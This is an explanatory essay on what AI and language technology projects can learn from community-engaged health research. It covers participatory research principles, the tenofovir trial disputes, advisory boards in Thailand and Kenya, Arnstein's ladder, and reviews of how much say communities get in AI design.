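# What AI and Language Technology Projects Can Learn from Community-Engaged Health Research

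## What community-engaged health research is and where it came from

In community-engaged research, people from the group concerned help shape or run the work. Their role can range from commenting on a draft questionnaire to running a study jointly with a university. Health researchers have worked this way for several decades, on asthma, pesticides, HIV and other health problems. People who build language technology, such as speech recognisers, translation systems and the language models behind chatbots, also depend on groups whose words they collect and whose lives their products affect, but they have far less practice at working with those groups. They can learn from health researchers, who have been doing it for much longer, though sometimes badly.

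### Who makes the decisions

In most academic research, academics choose the question, the method and what happens to the results. Faridi, Grunbaum and colleagues (2007), in *Community-based Participatory Research*, contrast this with community-based participatory research (CBPR), in which researchers and community members own the work together. CBPR is the most demanding form of community-engaged research because the partners share decisions at every stage, from picking the problem to publishing the results. Israel, Schulz and colleagues (1998), in *Review of Community-Based Research*, distinguish research *in* a community, which uses it only as a setting, from research *with* a community, which gives its members influence over the work.

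Patient and public involvement is the British and European term for patients and members of the public helping to plan, run or oversee research. A patient who takes a trial's pills is a subject, but she is "involved" if she also sits on the committee that chooses what the trial will measure. Patients' influence on such committees varies a great deal, and researchers commonly make the final decisions.

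A community advisory board is a standing group of community members who meet researchers regularly to discuss and advise on studies. *Good participatory practice* (2011), a set of guidelines from the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS) and the HIV-prevention advocacy organisation AVAC, describes the board as an independent advisory voice. Its members tell researchers about local views and tell their neighbours about planned studies. The research network or trial site often pays for the board, which makes it harder for the board to be independent.

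The names given to projects and their community boards are a poor guide to who holds power, so it is safer to ask who could have changed a given decision. *Community-Based Participatory Research* (Israel, Parker and colleagues, 2005) described six American centres for children's environmental health, whose funders required each of them to run a CBPR project. At the Johns Hopkins centre in Baltimore, an advisory board that included two school principals, a pastor, a nun and the parent of a child with asthma gave the investigators input on recruitment, data collection and the control group. In Detroit, a steering committee that included seven community organisations helped to define the research questions, design every survey and hire key staff. In Washington State, an 18-member body that was also called an advisory board helped to design the study and hire local staff.

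Sharing decisions also doesn't require everyone to do every job. *Community-Based Participatory Research for Health* (Wallerstein, Duran and colleagues, 2018), the field's main handbook, describes two Detroit partnerships whose steering committees chose not to take part in data entry and statistical analysis but continued to help interpret the results.

### Where the movement came from

Kurt Lewin, a German social psychologist, coined the term "action research" in the 1940s for a cycle in which people plan a change, carry it out and investigate what happened. In the tradition that grew from his work, teachers or staff join researchers as equals to make an institution run better, usually by consensus.

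A more openly political tradition arose in the 1970s, much of it in Latin America. Its best-known figure was Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator in exile, whose popular education had poor adults examine their own circumstances together and then act on them. Freire brought this approach to research, where he wanted the people scholars had treated as objects of study to join the inquiry. According to Wallerstein and colleagues, the name CBPR combines the "community-based" of American public health practice with the "participatory research" of Freire's tradition. The two traditions still have different aims, but a team that wants better recruitment and a team that wants to shift power can both describe their work in the same words.

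Indigenous communities had a harsher complaint about outside researchers. Wallerstein and colleagues note that as late as the 1960s, leading health journals were publishing descriptions of Indigenous peoples as primitive, unhygienic or dying out. Research that takes data, time or knowledge from a group and returns little or nothing to it is usually called extractive. Some of it also did harm, as in the Tuskegee study, whose doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, or the dispute over researchers' use of the Havasupai people's blood samples. Israel and her co-authors found in their 1998 review that the obstacle partnerships mentioned most often was lack of trust and respect. They attributed it partly to a long history of studies that neither benefited communities nor reported the findings to them.

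Community-engaged health research also grew out of HIV activism. In the 1980s people with AIDS organised, taught themselves the science and demanded a say in how researchers tested drugs. Community advisory boards first appeared in HIV research in the United States and Europe, then spread to HIV research worldwide. By 2004 activist groups in Africa, Asia and Europe knew one another well, and that year they came into conflict with the first trials of a pill to prevent HIV.

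### The tenofovir trials

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) means giving people who do not have HIV a drug that protects them from catching it. In 2004 and 2005, researchers with mostly American funding set out to test tenofovir, an HIV treatment made by Gilead, as a daily preventive pill. *HIV prevention clinical trials' community engagement guidelines* (Folayan and Peterson, 2020) gives the fullest account. The sites were in Cambodia, Cameroon, Nigeria and Thailand, while Malawi's national ethics committee withheld its approval. The participants were female sex workers, except in Thailand, where they were people who inject drugs. Some took tenofovir and others a placebo, and the researchers offered everyone counselling and male condoms.

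Much of the anger came from the trial's design. A prevention trial compares the number of infections in two groups, so it produces an answer only if some participants become infected. Some of these women would therefore contract HIV during the study, in countries where HIV medicines were scarce. Advocates at every site wanted guaranteed treatment for them. In Cambodia, where sex workers had their own union, the Women's Network for Unity, advocates also asked for insurance against injuries from the trial, and the researchers told them it was impossible. Advocates in Cameroon and Nigeria wanted female condoms and a better consent process. They had reason to worry about consent, since Folayan and Peterson found that the vast majority of Nigerian participants believed the study pill would protect them because they were unfamiliar with the idea of a placebo. Tenofovir was also the last line of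 treatment in Nigeria's national programme, so a participant who became infected and developed resistance to it would have had no other treatment available there.

The groups wrote letters, sent emails and sought meetings, but the researchers did not change the protocol, the document that specifies how a trial runs. The groups then turned to allies abroad, including the French activists of Act Up-Paris.

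The Cambodian trial was cancelled first. Its investigators had planned to recruit 960 sex workers, according to *Media reporting of tenofovir trials in Cambodia and Cameroon*. In July 2004 protesters shut down Gilead's booth at the International AIDS Conference in Bangkok. The Cambodian Prime Minister then stopped the trial before anyone had enrolled, and the health ministry gave no official reason.

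Singh and Mills (2005), in *The Abandoned Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV*, recount how the trial in Cameroon was halted after it had enrolled 400 participants. Activists alleged in the French media that the investigators, from the American organisation Family Health International, had intentionally let participants become infected and had provided only five counsellors for all 400. The Minister of Public Health halted the trial in February 2005, and an independent inquiry commissioned by the ministry reported the same month. Contrary to widespread rumour, nobody had injected participants with HIV and the tablets did not contain it. The inquiry called for more regular reporting and for accreditation of a satellite clinic, and would have let the trial resume once the sponsors had fixed certain administrative problems. In March, Family Health International itself closed the Nigerian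 trial, saying that the local team could not meet the required laboratory and operating standards, which left only the Thai trial running.

People still disagree about who was to blame. Singh and Mills called activists and journalists irresponsible, and pointed out that the investigators in West Africa had done preparatory research with the participants' community and used it to design the consent form. Chua, Ford and colleagues (2005), writing from Médecins Sans Frontières in Bangkok, replied in *The Tenofovir Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Trial in Thailand* that the Thai drug users' groups were well informed, and that the investigators had rebuffed them several times before consulting them at a very late stage. Folayan and Peterson, who drew on 62 interviews, reject the common story that activists from rich countries had prompted the local groups to object. Folayan belongs to the Nigerian advocacy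 society that took part in the dispute, so this is partly a participant's account.

Later practice has moved closer to what the local groups wanted, though. Under international ethics guidance, the prevention package for trial participants who inject drugs now includes clean needles, and research teams should arrange access to HIV treatment before a trial starts. Closing the trials may still have done harm. PrEP works, and the World Health Organization recommended it in September 2015 for people at substantial risk of HIV, according to *Community Inclusion in PrEP Demonstration Projects*. If the closures delayed that result, people at risk waited longer for an effective drug. Earlier negotiation might have prevented this, since most of what the groups wanted concerned the care of participants and would not have changed the scientific question.

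### Good Participatory Practice

In 2005 UNAIDS, the International AIDS Society and the Gates Foundation brought researchers and activists together to work out what had gone wrong. Those meetings led to the Good Participatory Practice guidelines, which UNAIDS and AVAC published in 2007 and revised in 2011. The guidelines are addressed to the people who fund and run HIV prevention trials. An older standard, Good Clinical Practice, covers the relationship between an investigator and a trial participant. The newer guidelines also cover relationships with "community stakeholders", meaning the population from which a trial will recruit, people living nearby, local HIV groups and others the trial affects locally.

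The 2011 edition covers 16 areas of work, from preparatory research and site selection to access to the product after the trial. Sponsors should set aside money and staff time for engagement. Research teams should keep written records of what people asked for, what the team did and what remains unresolved. This responds to the 2004 complaint that people raised concerns and saw no result. Communities also have a right to refuse a trial in their area, although UNAIDS and AVAC concede that local groups may well disagree. The guidelines do not bind sponsors that have not adopted them.

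Folayan and Peterson think the guidelines do not change the imbalance of power. They argue that researchers can now complete a list of activities and call it engagement while still controlling the trial's design. Nigerian scientists, for example, asked unsuccessfully for the tenofovir study to monitor malaria. The criticism is slightly too strong, since protocol development is one of the 16 areas the guidelines cover, although commenting on a protocol involves communities much less than writing it together with researchers would.

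AVAC's *Embedding Good Participatory Practice in PURPOSE 1* (2026) describes how a community accountability group influenced Gilead's trial of lenacapavir, a long-acting injection for PrEP, among women in South Africa and Uganda. Members of the group read the protocol before the study began. Their pressure helped to open the trial to adolescents and to let women who became pregnant stay in it after giving consent again. Gilead disbanded the group once the results were out, before the decisions on licensing and price. AVAC helped to write the Good Participatory Practice guidelines and its staff sat in the group, so it has an interest in presenting the work as a success. That makes its open account of how the group ended more credible.

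### The nine principles of CBPR

Good Participatory Practice suits a large trial whose sponsor keeps control. CBPR researchers aim higher, and the nearest thing they have to a common standard is a list of principles that Barbara Israel and her co-authors have kept revising since 1998. The list in the 1998 review had eight entries. By 2005 Israel and colleagues had reworked it into the nine that people now usually cite, the main addition being long-term commitment. In plain words, and with examples mostly from the Detroit partnerships in Wallerstein and colleagues' handbook, they are:

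1. Treat a community as people who feel that they belong together. A city may contain several such groups, or be only a collection of strangers. For one New Jersey centre the community was the autism community of four states.
2. Build on what is already there, such as skills, friendships, churches and local associations.
3. Share power fairly in every phase of the research. The board of Detroit's urban research centre goes ahead with a decision only if each partner is at least 70 per cent in favour, so a majority cannot simply outvote one organisation.
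4. Learn from each other. Academics brought a general model of how stress harms health to a project on Detroit's East Side, and the steering committee worked out a local version of it.
5. Balance knowledge with action, so that all partners benefit. In a Detroit study of walking groups, half the participants began at once and the other half waited eight weeks before they began. The researchers got their comparison group, and nobody went without the programme.
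6. Work on problems that matter locally, and look for causes beyond the individual's body and habits. Health workers from the East Side put relations with the police and children's safety on their list along with diabetes.
7. Work in cycles, in which results lead to action and the action raises the next question.
8. Report the findings to all partners in language they can use, and involve them in publishing. A Detroit asthma project had a subcommittee, half from the university and half from the community, that spent several months drafting rules on who would be a co-author.
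9. Stay. The relationship should outlast any one grant, and some goals, such as reducing pollution in a neighbourhood, may take decades.

The 2018 handbook has a tenth principle, on facing racism and class differences within the partnership. Israel and her co-authors present all ten as ideals to work toward gradually, and they advise against imposing the list on a new partnership. They took nearly two years to negotiate their own first set. A language technology team may plan, build and release a product in less time.

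### How a language technology project runs

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of building computer systems for written, spoken or signed language. Suppose a team wants to make a speech recogniser, software that turns speech into text, for clinics in a region with a strong dialect.

The work starts when the team, its managers or its funder decides what the system should do, which languages it should cover, and how well it must perform. Market size and the supply of existing data affect these decisions. Patients and nurses seldom take part in them.

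Next the team collects recordings of speech, which may come from broadcasts, call centres or volunteers who read sentences aloud. For systems that handle text, most of the material comes from the web. At this stage the speakers and writers are sources of data, and many never learn that their words were collected.

Next, workers label each item with the answer that the system should learn to give, such as the words in a recording, whether a comment is abusive, or which of two chatbot replies is better. The project team writes the instructions and pays for the work, often through a contractor. If the instructions require a worker to "correct" dialect words into the standard language, she can usually only comply or leave. Her knowledge of the dialect goes into the product only where the instructions allow it.

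In training, a computer adjusts the many numbers that make up the model until its output comes close to the labelled answers. Many teams now start from a foundation model, a large model that a company has trained on very broad data, and adapt it with a smaller dataset of their own. The company has already made many of the decisions about data, and neither the team nor the patients can change them.

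For evaluation, the team runs the system on recordings that it held back from training. The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If a system gets six words wrong, misses three and adds one in a 100-word passage, its word error rate is 10 per cent. The rate depends heavily on whose speech is in the test. Suppose dialect speakers supply 5 per cent of the words, and the system's error rate is 40 per cent for them and 8 per cent for everyone else. The overall rate is 9.6 per cent, which looks respectable. The formula also gives every word the same weight, so dropping "no" from "no chest pain" counts the same as dropping "the". A nurse would probably have objected to that if the team had consulted her when choosing the measure.

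The last stage is release, when the team puts the system on sale or online, sets the terms of use and begins to collect complaints. The affected group is now involved again, as customers or as patients whose words the clinic enters into the system.

So affected people mostly enter an NLP project as sources of data or as paid labellers, after others have defined the task and before others choose the test. The women in the tenofovir trials were in much the same position, since the researchers needed them but had written the protocol before they arrived. Some NLP researchers have proposed a community-based NLP that would give affected people a share in those earlier and later decisions. Fair wages for labellers are welcome but would not be enough. A company can pay every transcriber properly and still run an extractive project if the dialect's speakers end up with a recogniser that fails on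 their speech and no say over what happens to their recordings.

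## Who counts as the community, and who can speak for it

A team that wants to give a dialect's speakers a say must first decide who those speakers are and which of them to invite. Health researchers have struggled with both decisions. Two of their advisory groups, on the Thai-Myanmar border and the Kenyan coast, settled them in very different ways.

### What makes a group a community

A community can be a group of people who share a place, an identity, a cause or a situation, such as having the same illness. Kamuya, Marsh and colleagues (2013), in *Engaging Communities to Strengthen Research Ethics in Low-Income Settings*, add that many people belong to several communities at once, and that in most health research outsiders are the first to define the community's boundaries.

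A large research programme in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, defined its community "for practical purposes" as the residents of the area where it already ran most of its studies, according to *Evolution of a programme to engage school students with health research*. Staff therefore knew exactly whom to consult, but the definition was based on where the programme worked, not on any tie that residents felt. *It's like these CHCs don't exist, are they featured anywhere?* quotes the Kenyan health ministry's stricter definition, which requires shared values and customs and a social structure that members have developed together. By that standard, the roughly 240,000 people in the Kilifi area were probably many communities.

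The boundaries of a language community, meaning the people who use a particular language, dialect or sign language, are even harder to draw. The 12 members of the Thai-Myanmar border board in 2012 spoke two forms of Karen between them, as well as Kachin, Burmese and Thai. A team building a Karen speech recogniser has to choose a form, and may leave out many of the people it thinks it is serving. A granddaughter who understands Karen but answers in Thai would contribute little to a set of recordings, yet she may be the one who uses a translation system to talk to her grandmother's doctor.

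Speakers also disagree about their own language. A schoolteacher may want a recogniser to turn dialect into standard spelling because her pupils have exams, while a local poet may want every dialect word kept, and neither represents the views of the whole community. Even a group's name can cause offence. Perrone, Kanthawang and Cheah (2024), in *A hill tribe community advisory board in Northern Thailand*, report that members of a newer board asked researchers to use names such as Lisu and Akha, and to drop "Muser" and "Ee-gaw", which they consider derogatory. If a widely shared dataset used such a name as a label, the name could spread to products built on it.

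It is probably better to define the community separately for each decision, starting with the people whom errors would affect. For a speech recogniser in a clinic, those people are the patients who speak the dialect, whether or not they feel any loyalty to it, and the nurses who must rely on the transcripts.

### Representing ideas and representing experience

A team cannot invite everyone it wants to hear from. Pratt, Cheah and Marsh (2020), in *Solidarity and Community Engagement in Global Health Research*, borrow a distinction from political philosophy between representing a group's ideas and representing its experience. Someone who represents a group's ideas puts forward its beliefs and preferences but need not resemble its members. Most politicians in modern democracies work this way. Someone who represents a group's experience has lived as its members live.

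Kamuya and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between people who speak on behalf of a community and people who are typical of it. Those who speak for it tend to be religious elders or leaders of large women's groups, who are used to making themselves heard. Typical members may be quieter, but they often know more about everyday troubles, including those of the poorest.

Pratt and colleagues lean towards choosing representatives for their experience, as part of their argument that engagement should build solidarity. It would be a mistake, though, to treat involving typical members as a substitute for a mandate from the community. A patient whose words a speech recogniser keeps getting wrong can explain the errors and how they affect her. But she may not know whether her neighbours would let a company keep their recordings, and nobody has authorised her to agree on their behalf.

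### The board on the Thai-Myanmar border

The Shoklo Malaria Research Unit has combined free health care with research along the Thai-Myanmar border since 1986. Most people there are migrants or refugees from Myanmar, and many live in unsafe conditions. In January 2009 the unit set up the Tak Province Border Community Ethics Advisory Board. For most of its history, the board has had 12 to 15 members and has met every four to six weeks. By June 2025 it had 19 members, according to *Engagement with migrant communities at the Thai-Myanmar border* (Khirikoekkong, Maung Lwin and colleagues, 2025).

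*Motivations and perceptions of community advisory boards* (Lwin, Cheah and colleagues, 2014) describes the board's 12 members in 2012. Nine were men. Three members were teachers, three were charity workers and three were farmers, and the others were a pastor, a village officer and a housewife. Four had been to university. None had been elected. Most said they had chosen to join, while official committees had assigned a few, perhaps because they held a travel permit or spoke several languages. Pratt and colleagues call the members better-off people within a marginalised community, since they could read and leave work for a meeting. They also quote a 2010 account in which the board's organisers call the members "self-appointed" and say the members agree that they are not true representatives.

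This design gives the unit a group that becomes good at the job. Seven of the 12 members had served since the beginning, and the board had by then considered 28 studies. In one, researchers wanted to test doses of primaquine, a drug that stops one kind of malaria from relapsing but can destroy red blood cells in people with a common inherited condition. They proposed to keep blood donors on standby. Members accepted the medical risk because a better treatment could help many local people. They then argued intensely over whether to pay the donors, who were not in the study, for their time. The board had never discussed paying people outside a study, and a newcomer might not have thought to raise the question.

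The board design is weaker at conveying the views of people outside the board. Few members had told more than a handful of neighbours that the board existed. One had told nobody, and a teacher thought it safer not to mention it because she was not allowed to cross the border. Status also affected what members said in meetings. "If they speak first I don't want to disagree," one charity worker said. Members may also have held back some criticism in interviews, because they relied on the unit for health care and the interviewer was the staff member who ran their meetings.

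Outsiders can easily mistake such a board for a representative of the community. *Optimal gestational weight gain and pregnancy outcomes, by BMI and height*, a study of pregnant women on the border, lists the board's approval under ethics and calls the board "the local body representing the community". A language technology company could use an advisory group in the same way, to suggest that a community had consented when nobody was in a position to consent for it.

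The newer board in Chiang Rai, which Perrone and colleagues modelled on this one, shows how better-off people end up on boards even when researchers want otherwise. The team had hoped to recruit mostly farmers and day labourers, but local people advised against it because meetings would need translation into every hill tribe language and farm work would keep members away. The team instead looked for respected figures who could read and write Thai. The board's 15 members have been useful, for instance in pointing out that hill tribe families do not normally use teaspoons, which researchers had been using to explain how much blood they would take. But the border board has managed with constant translation for years, so the language barrier in Chiang Rai was more a matter of cost and convenience than of impossibility.

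### The network in Kilifi

The programme in Kilifi is a partnership between the Kenya Medical Research Institute (KEMRI) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. Its staff set out to find typical residents and have since changed their method.

The first network had 140 members. Local organisations nominated candidates in most areas, and chiefs did so in three. Residents then voted on the nominees at public meetings. They accepted everyone the organisations had nominated but rejected three of the chiefs' choices, partly because these people did not live in the area. Kamuya and colleagues compared the members with census data and found a fairly similar balance of men and women. All the members had been to school, compared with 42 per cent of the population, though this exaggerates the gap because nearly half the population were children under 15. About a quarter of residents followed traditional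 religions, but none of the members said they did.

The staff traced part of this to the organisations, because only one resident in eleven belonged to an active organisation and the most vulnerable residents were the least likely to belong. In the next round, residents chose members directly at 43 public meetings, which drew an average of 250 people each. Elections now take place every three years. The *Community and Public Engagement 2016-2021 Evaluation Report*, by Davies, Jao and colleagues, reports that about 8,000 people attended 16 meetings in 2018 and elected 225 representatives. *Who should decide about children's and adolescents' participation in health research?* explains that residents are asked to choose typical people and that the only fixed rule is gender balance.

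Elections have brought in people whom the border board would probably have missed. Some representatives at the 2019 training could not fill in the questionnaire because they could not read. Kamuya and colleagues still expected the poorest and least literate people to be under-represented, and later surveys found that representatives were more likely than their neighbours to have secondary schooling. *Participation in primary health care through community-level health committees in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review of 15 studies, reports worse failures elsewhere: opaque elections in Kenya and Burundi, and villages where leaders appointed themselves and their friends.

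One drawback of choosing typical people is that some don't know what health research is. Before the 2019 training, 114 participants could not say what it was, and 88 still could not afterwards. Such members can describe how a study looks from a homestead, but they will need a lot of help to find flaws in its protocol. The network also costs about £17,000 a year to run, excluding the salaries of the staff who manage it.

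Election also changes the role. The programme wanted people who would pass on ordinary views, but voters expected them to win jobs, treatment and other benefits for the area. One representative said residents had threatened to reject him at the next election because he never visited them. Some representatives wanted to follow up people who had refused to join studies, but staff would not allow it because they feared it would put pressure on those people. Others warned that they could turn the community against KEMRI if it ignored their requests. According to Davies and colleagues, representatives are always reluctant to give up their seats.

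A small, experienced board like the one on the border suits close work on a language technology team's drafts, such as labelling instructions or a consent form, while an elected network suits broader questions, such as whether speakers would accept a speech recogniser in their clinic at all. The KEMRI-Wellcome Trust Research Programme itself no longer relies on one kind of representative. Its 2024 summary of its work describes using both typical residents and spokespeople, and making separate efforts to reach the people it is least likely to hear from.

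### How AI projects find their participants

Participatory AI projects involve affected people in designing or building AI systems. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined recruitment in 37 such projects and interviewed five researchers about their experiences. The projects mostly recruited a system's future users or the people who produced and labelled its data. AI researchers usually made the first approach, often through organisations, but also through social media, advertisements and formal events. Many projects did not report important details of how they had found people.

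Some affected people are neither users nor data workers. In one healthcare project in the collection, developers involved the health workers who would use the tool but not the patients it concerned, partly because patients were harder to engage. In the clinic example, this would mean consulting nurses about the recogniser but not the people whose speech it gets wrong.

Kim and colleagues chose the projects for variety, so the collection cannot show how common each practice is. They drew the five interviewees from their own professional circles, and none of the five spoke for a community group. Still, the Kilifi example shows why the reliance on organisations is worrying. A team that recruited only through local associations there would have had no direct contact with ten out of eleven residents. An association's leader might describe those residents accurately, but the team would have no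 way to check.

Organisations are still the sensible place to start, since they know people and can warn a team about its mistakes. The team then needs to recruit people without going through these organisations, such as by approaching patients in a waiting room or holding an open meeting in the dialect. It should also pay participants enough that they can afford to miss work. The Chiang Rai board pays roughly a semi-skilled labourer's daily wage, plus travel. The team should publish how it found its participants and whom it failed to reach.

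### When members disagree about which words hurt

Some researchers use language models to search medical records for words that stigmatise patients. *From Context to Care* (Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter, 2025), a commentary on one such system, points out that a term one group considers respectful may insult another, and that people within a group disagree too. Autism is a familiar example. Many autistic adults prefer "autistic person", while many parents and clinicians prefer "person with autism".

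The usual way to build such a system hides the dispute. Several people label each sentence, and the team treats the majority answer as correct. If 60 per cent of labellers find a phrase harmless and 40 per cent find it demeaning, the system learns that it is harmless. It might have learned the opposite if the team had recruited more autistic adults and fewer parents, so the choice of labellers settles the question without debate.

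Haldar and colleagues suggest drawing out these conflicting values and adjusting systems to each community. That helps when two groups differ, but not when members of the same group disagree. In that case, the team can record each answer and who gave it, and have the system mark the phrase as disputed. A doctor can then ask the patient which word she prefers. Where a group largely agrees, as the Chiang Rai members did about "Muser", a plain warning is enough.

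### When hearing people build sign-language systems

Sign languages are full languages with their own grammar, and deaf people are the main group that depends on them. A hearing child of deaf parents may have signed since infancy, while a deaf person whose school allowed only speech may not have learned to sign until adulthood. If fluency decided who belonged to the language community, the hearing signer would sometimes have the stronger claim.

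But she does not have the same experience. She can telephone a doctor, and she has never sat in a hospital waiting for an interpreter who did not come. Suppose a company offers hospitals an animated figure that signs. Hearing staff may see it as a service where there was none before. Deaf patients may reasonably fear that the hospital will use it as an excuse to stop booking human interpreters. Interpreters also have a stake, because they could lose work.

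Relying on hearing signers can also affect the data. Researchers have often trained and tested translation systems on RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather, a collection of interpreted weather forecasts from German television. An interpreter keeping up with a broadcast may well sign differently from deaf friends in conversation, so a system could score well on these recordings and still translate such conversations poorly.

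Hearing people who sign fluently can do much of the labelling, but they are poor judges of whether deaf people need a product or would find its signing acceptable. One deaf employee cannot judge this for all deaf people either, because they differ in age, region and schooling, and some are also blind and sign by touch.

### When a language model stands in for people

A team short of time can now skip recruitment by describing a person to a language model, such as a 60-year-old farmer who speaks a certain dialect, and asking the model to answer as that person would. Thousands of answers cost very little, and nobody has to cross a dangerous border to give them. The method also spares people who are tired of researchers' questions.

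*Population Fidelity* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons between simulated answers and real surveys, in which models came close to the average response of a whole population. They did worse on the range of opinion and on how opinions vary with age, class and other characteristics, and they tended to flatten the views of smaller groups. In 2025 work that the paper describes, the errors also varied arbitrarily across models and topics, so a team cannot correct them by measuring the error once and subtracting it everywhere.

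A model can match a community's average opinion and still misrepresent the groups within it. Suppose half of a dialect's speakers are under 40, and 80 per cent of this younger half want a recogniser to keep dialect words, compared with 20 per cent of the older half. Overall, 50 per cent want it. A model that gives every simulated speaker a 50 per cent chance of saying yes will match the total but be wrong by 30 points about each age group. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) warns against taking a matching total as proof that a model has simulated the people behind it.

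Models also have difficulty representing people with several relevant characteristics. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) estimates that a model can represent only one or two dimensions of identity at a time, while an elderly deaf woman who farms and uses a minority language has at least five.

Models are improving quickly, and some older comparisons tested systems that companies have since replaced, so the errors may shrink. They will probably shrink last for groups that have written little online, whose languages are often the ones existing products serve worst. Asking a language model whether a language model serves people well is also somewhat circular, since both may have been trained on the same web pages and have the same gaps.

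Even a more accurate simulation could not fully replace community members. The residents of Kilifi could reject a chief's nominee, and the border board could argue for paying blood donors. A simulated farmer is not accountable to any neighbours and cannot refuse to share his recordings. A team can reasonably use a model to find confusing questions in a draft survey before real people spend time on it, but it should then discard the simulated answers.

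## How much say participants have

After finding suitable participants, a team must decide how much influence to give them. It might show them a finished product and ask for their approval, or it might let them stop the project. The best-known scale for classifying these arrangements comes from American city planning.

### Arnstein's ladder

In the 1960s the Model Cities programme offered American cities federal money to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, on condition that residents had access to the decisions. Sherry Arnstein had been the programme's chief adviser on citizen participation, and had seen how loosely many mayors read that condition. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, defined participation as power and ranked eight kinds of it, from the least power to the most:

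1. Manipulation. Officials put residents on a committee to win their support. Some neighbourhood councils signed proposals for a new service centre without learning that it would only refer people to the same old agencies.
2. Therapy. Officials treat the participants as the problem. A father in Pennsylvania complained after a hospital doctor sent his sick baby home and the baby died. The local agency's board invited him to child-care sessions for parents.
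3. Informing. Officials tell residents about a plan, often late, and give them no way to respond.
4. Consultation. Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing. In survey after survey, poor mothers asked for small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else they could have asked for, such as free health insurance.
5. Placation. A few residents get seats on a board, where the other members can outvote them.
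6. Partnership. Residents and officials negotiate, and neither side can change the rules alone. In Philadelphia a residents' council won five of 11 seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for its own staff, and the right to review every plan before it went to the city council.
7. Delegated power. Residents hold the majority. A neighbourhood corporation in New Haven had 11 of 21 seats and received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant.
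8. Citizen control. Residents run the programme themselves, as Black farmers did in an Alabama marketing cooperative with 1,150 members.

Arnstein dismissed manipulation and therapy as no participation at all. She called informing, consultation and placation tokenism when officials offered nothing more.

She meant the ladder to provoke and knew it was crude. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither residents nor officials agree among themselves. Hiring poor residents could belong on any rung, since an official might want their knowledge or might want to keep them quiet. She also found that only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and that in all but one of these, residents had forced the city to do so with angry demands. The groups in the tenofovir dispute had a similar experience, having tried letters and meetings first.

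### The five levels used in public health

Public health workers often use a milder scale. *Use of community participation interventions to improve child immunisation* takes its version, which has five levels, from the International Association for Public Participation. A health team can inform people about a programme, consult them while preparing it, involve them so that their concerns are considered in the decision, collaborate with them as partners, or empower them to make decisions and run the work. *The role of community engagement toward ensuring healthy lives* describes a World Health Organization framework with the same five levels. In some versions, the top level means supporting projects that the community started itself.

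This scale has no category for manipulation or therapy. A reviewer would have to classify one of Arnstein's rubber-stamp committees as "consult" or "involve", so the scale is poor at detecting bad faith. Both scales also tend to assume that professionals start the engagement. *The Ecology of Engagement* points out that patients can start it too, by telling a doctor about a drug's side effects or by training health professionals.

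Suppose a company that runs an online forum wants software to detect hate speech. It pays workers to label thousands of posts, and its labelling rules tell them which posts count as hateful. The rules matter a great deal to speakers of African American English. Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Data Equity*, recall earlier research on Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic a text is, which gave disproportionately high scores to tweets with features of that dialect. Its speakers therefore risk losing harmless posts, and many are also targets of real hate. The company could give them very different amounts of say over the rules:

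| Level | What the company does | What speakers can change | Nearest rung on Arnstein's ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Publishes the rules and the reasons for them | Nothing | Informing |
| Consult | Asks for comments on a draft, then decides alone | Whatever the company chooses to accept | Consultation |
| Involve | Works through disputed posts with a panel of speakers during the drafting, and explains how it used their advice | The options under discussion, though the company still decides | Placation |
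| Collaborate | Writes the rules with speakers on a joint committee | Any rule, with the company's agreement | Partnership |
| Empower | Pays a speakers' organisation to write the rules and oversee the labelling | Any rule, and whether to use the software at all | Delegated power or citizen control |

The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy. It would be manipulation if the company asked three well-known speakers to approve finished rules and then printed their names in the launch announcement. Sending people who complain about deleted posts to a workshop on polite writing would be therapy.

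### How much say people get in practice

Cooper, Horne and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research*, looked for projects in which community members helped develop technology as part of the research team. From 1,397 search results, published between 2000 and July 2021, they kept 47 papers. Communities identified the problem in 14 of the projects, while researchers relied mainly on their own knowledge in the other 33. Researchers shared control over planning and data collection with communities in 33 projects, over the product in 27, and over data analysis in only four. Cooper and colleagues could count only what papers reported, so communities may have had more say than this. But these projects set out to collaborate, and ordinary computing research probably shares much less control.

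In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them help shape the system's purpose, and only eight let them influence the model itself, for instance by choosing what information it uses or how certain a prediction must be before the system acts on it. None let them decide against using AI. On the forum, this would let users improve the wording of the notice on a deleted post but not the rule for deleting it. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the projects, and only 18 projects went back to the same people more than once. The interviewees blamed deadlines, limited funding and targets set by senior managers.

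Health AI seems to do worse still, although the usual figure is a rough estimate. In *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research*, Loftus, Balch and colleagues (2024) searched three medical databases up to January 2023 and found 21 articles with community involvement, which they put at 0.2 per cent of about 10,880 articles on AI in health care. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "community" and "involve", so they will have missed projects that used other words. They estimated the total number of articles from a second search and did not screen its results.

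The definition of community involvement used to select the 21 studies is also very generous. A study qualified if it used data from anywhere outside an academic hospital. One used posts from the Twitter accounts of American state health insurance agencies. Only one included community members in the design, and they were local paediatricians and county child protection services. That study built a language model that searched medical records for signs of child abuse.

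Most of the work these three reviews cover came before chatbots were in wide use, and the field has changed a great deal since. Newer counts exist for narrower areas. In *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies of counterspeech, which means answering hateful posts instead of deleting them, from a search in March 2025. By their coding, six studies consulted the people with a stake in the work, and another four did so or perhaps went slightly further. Nearly half of the studies reused an existing dataset.

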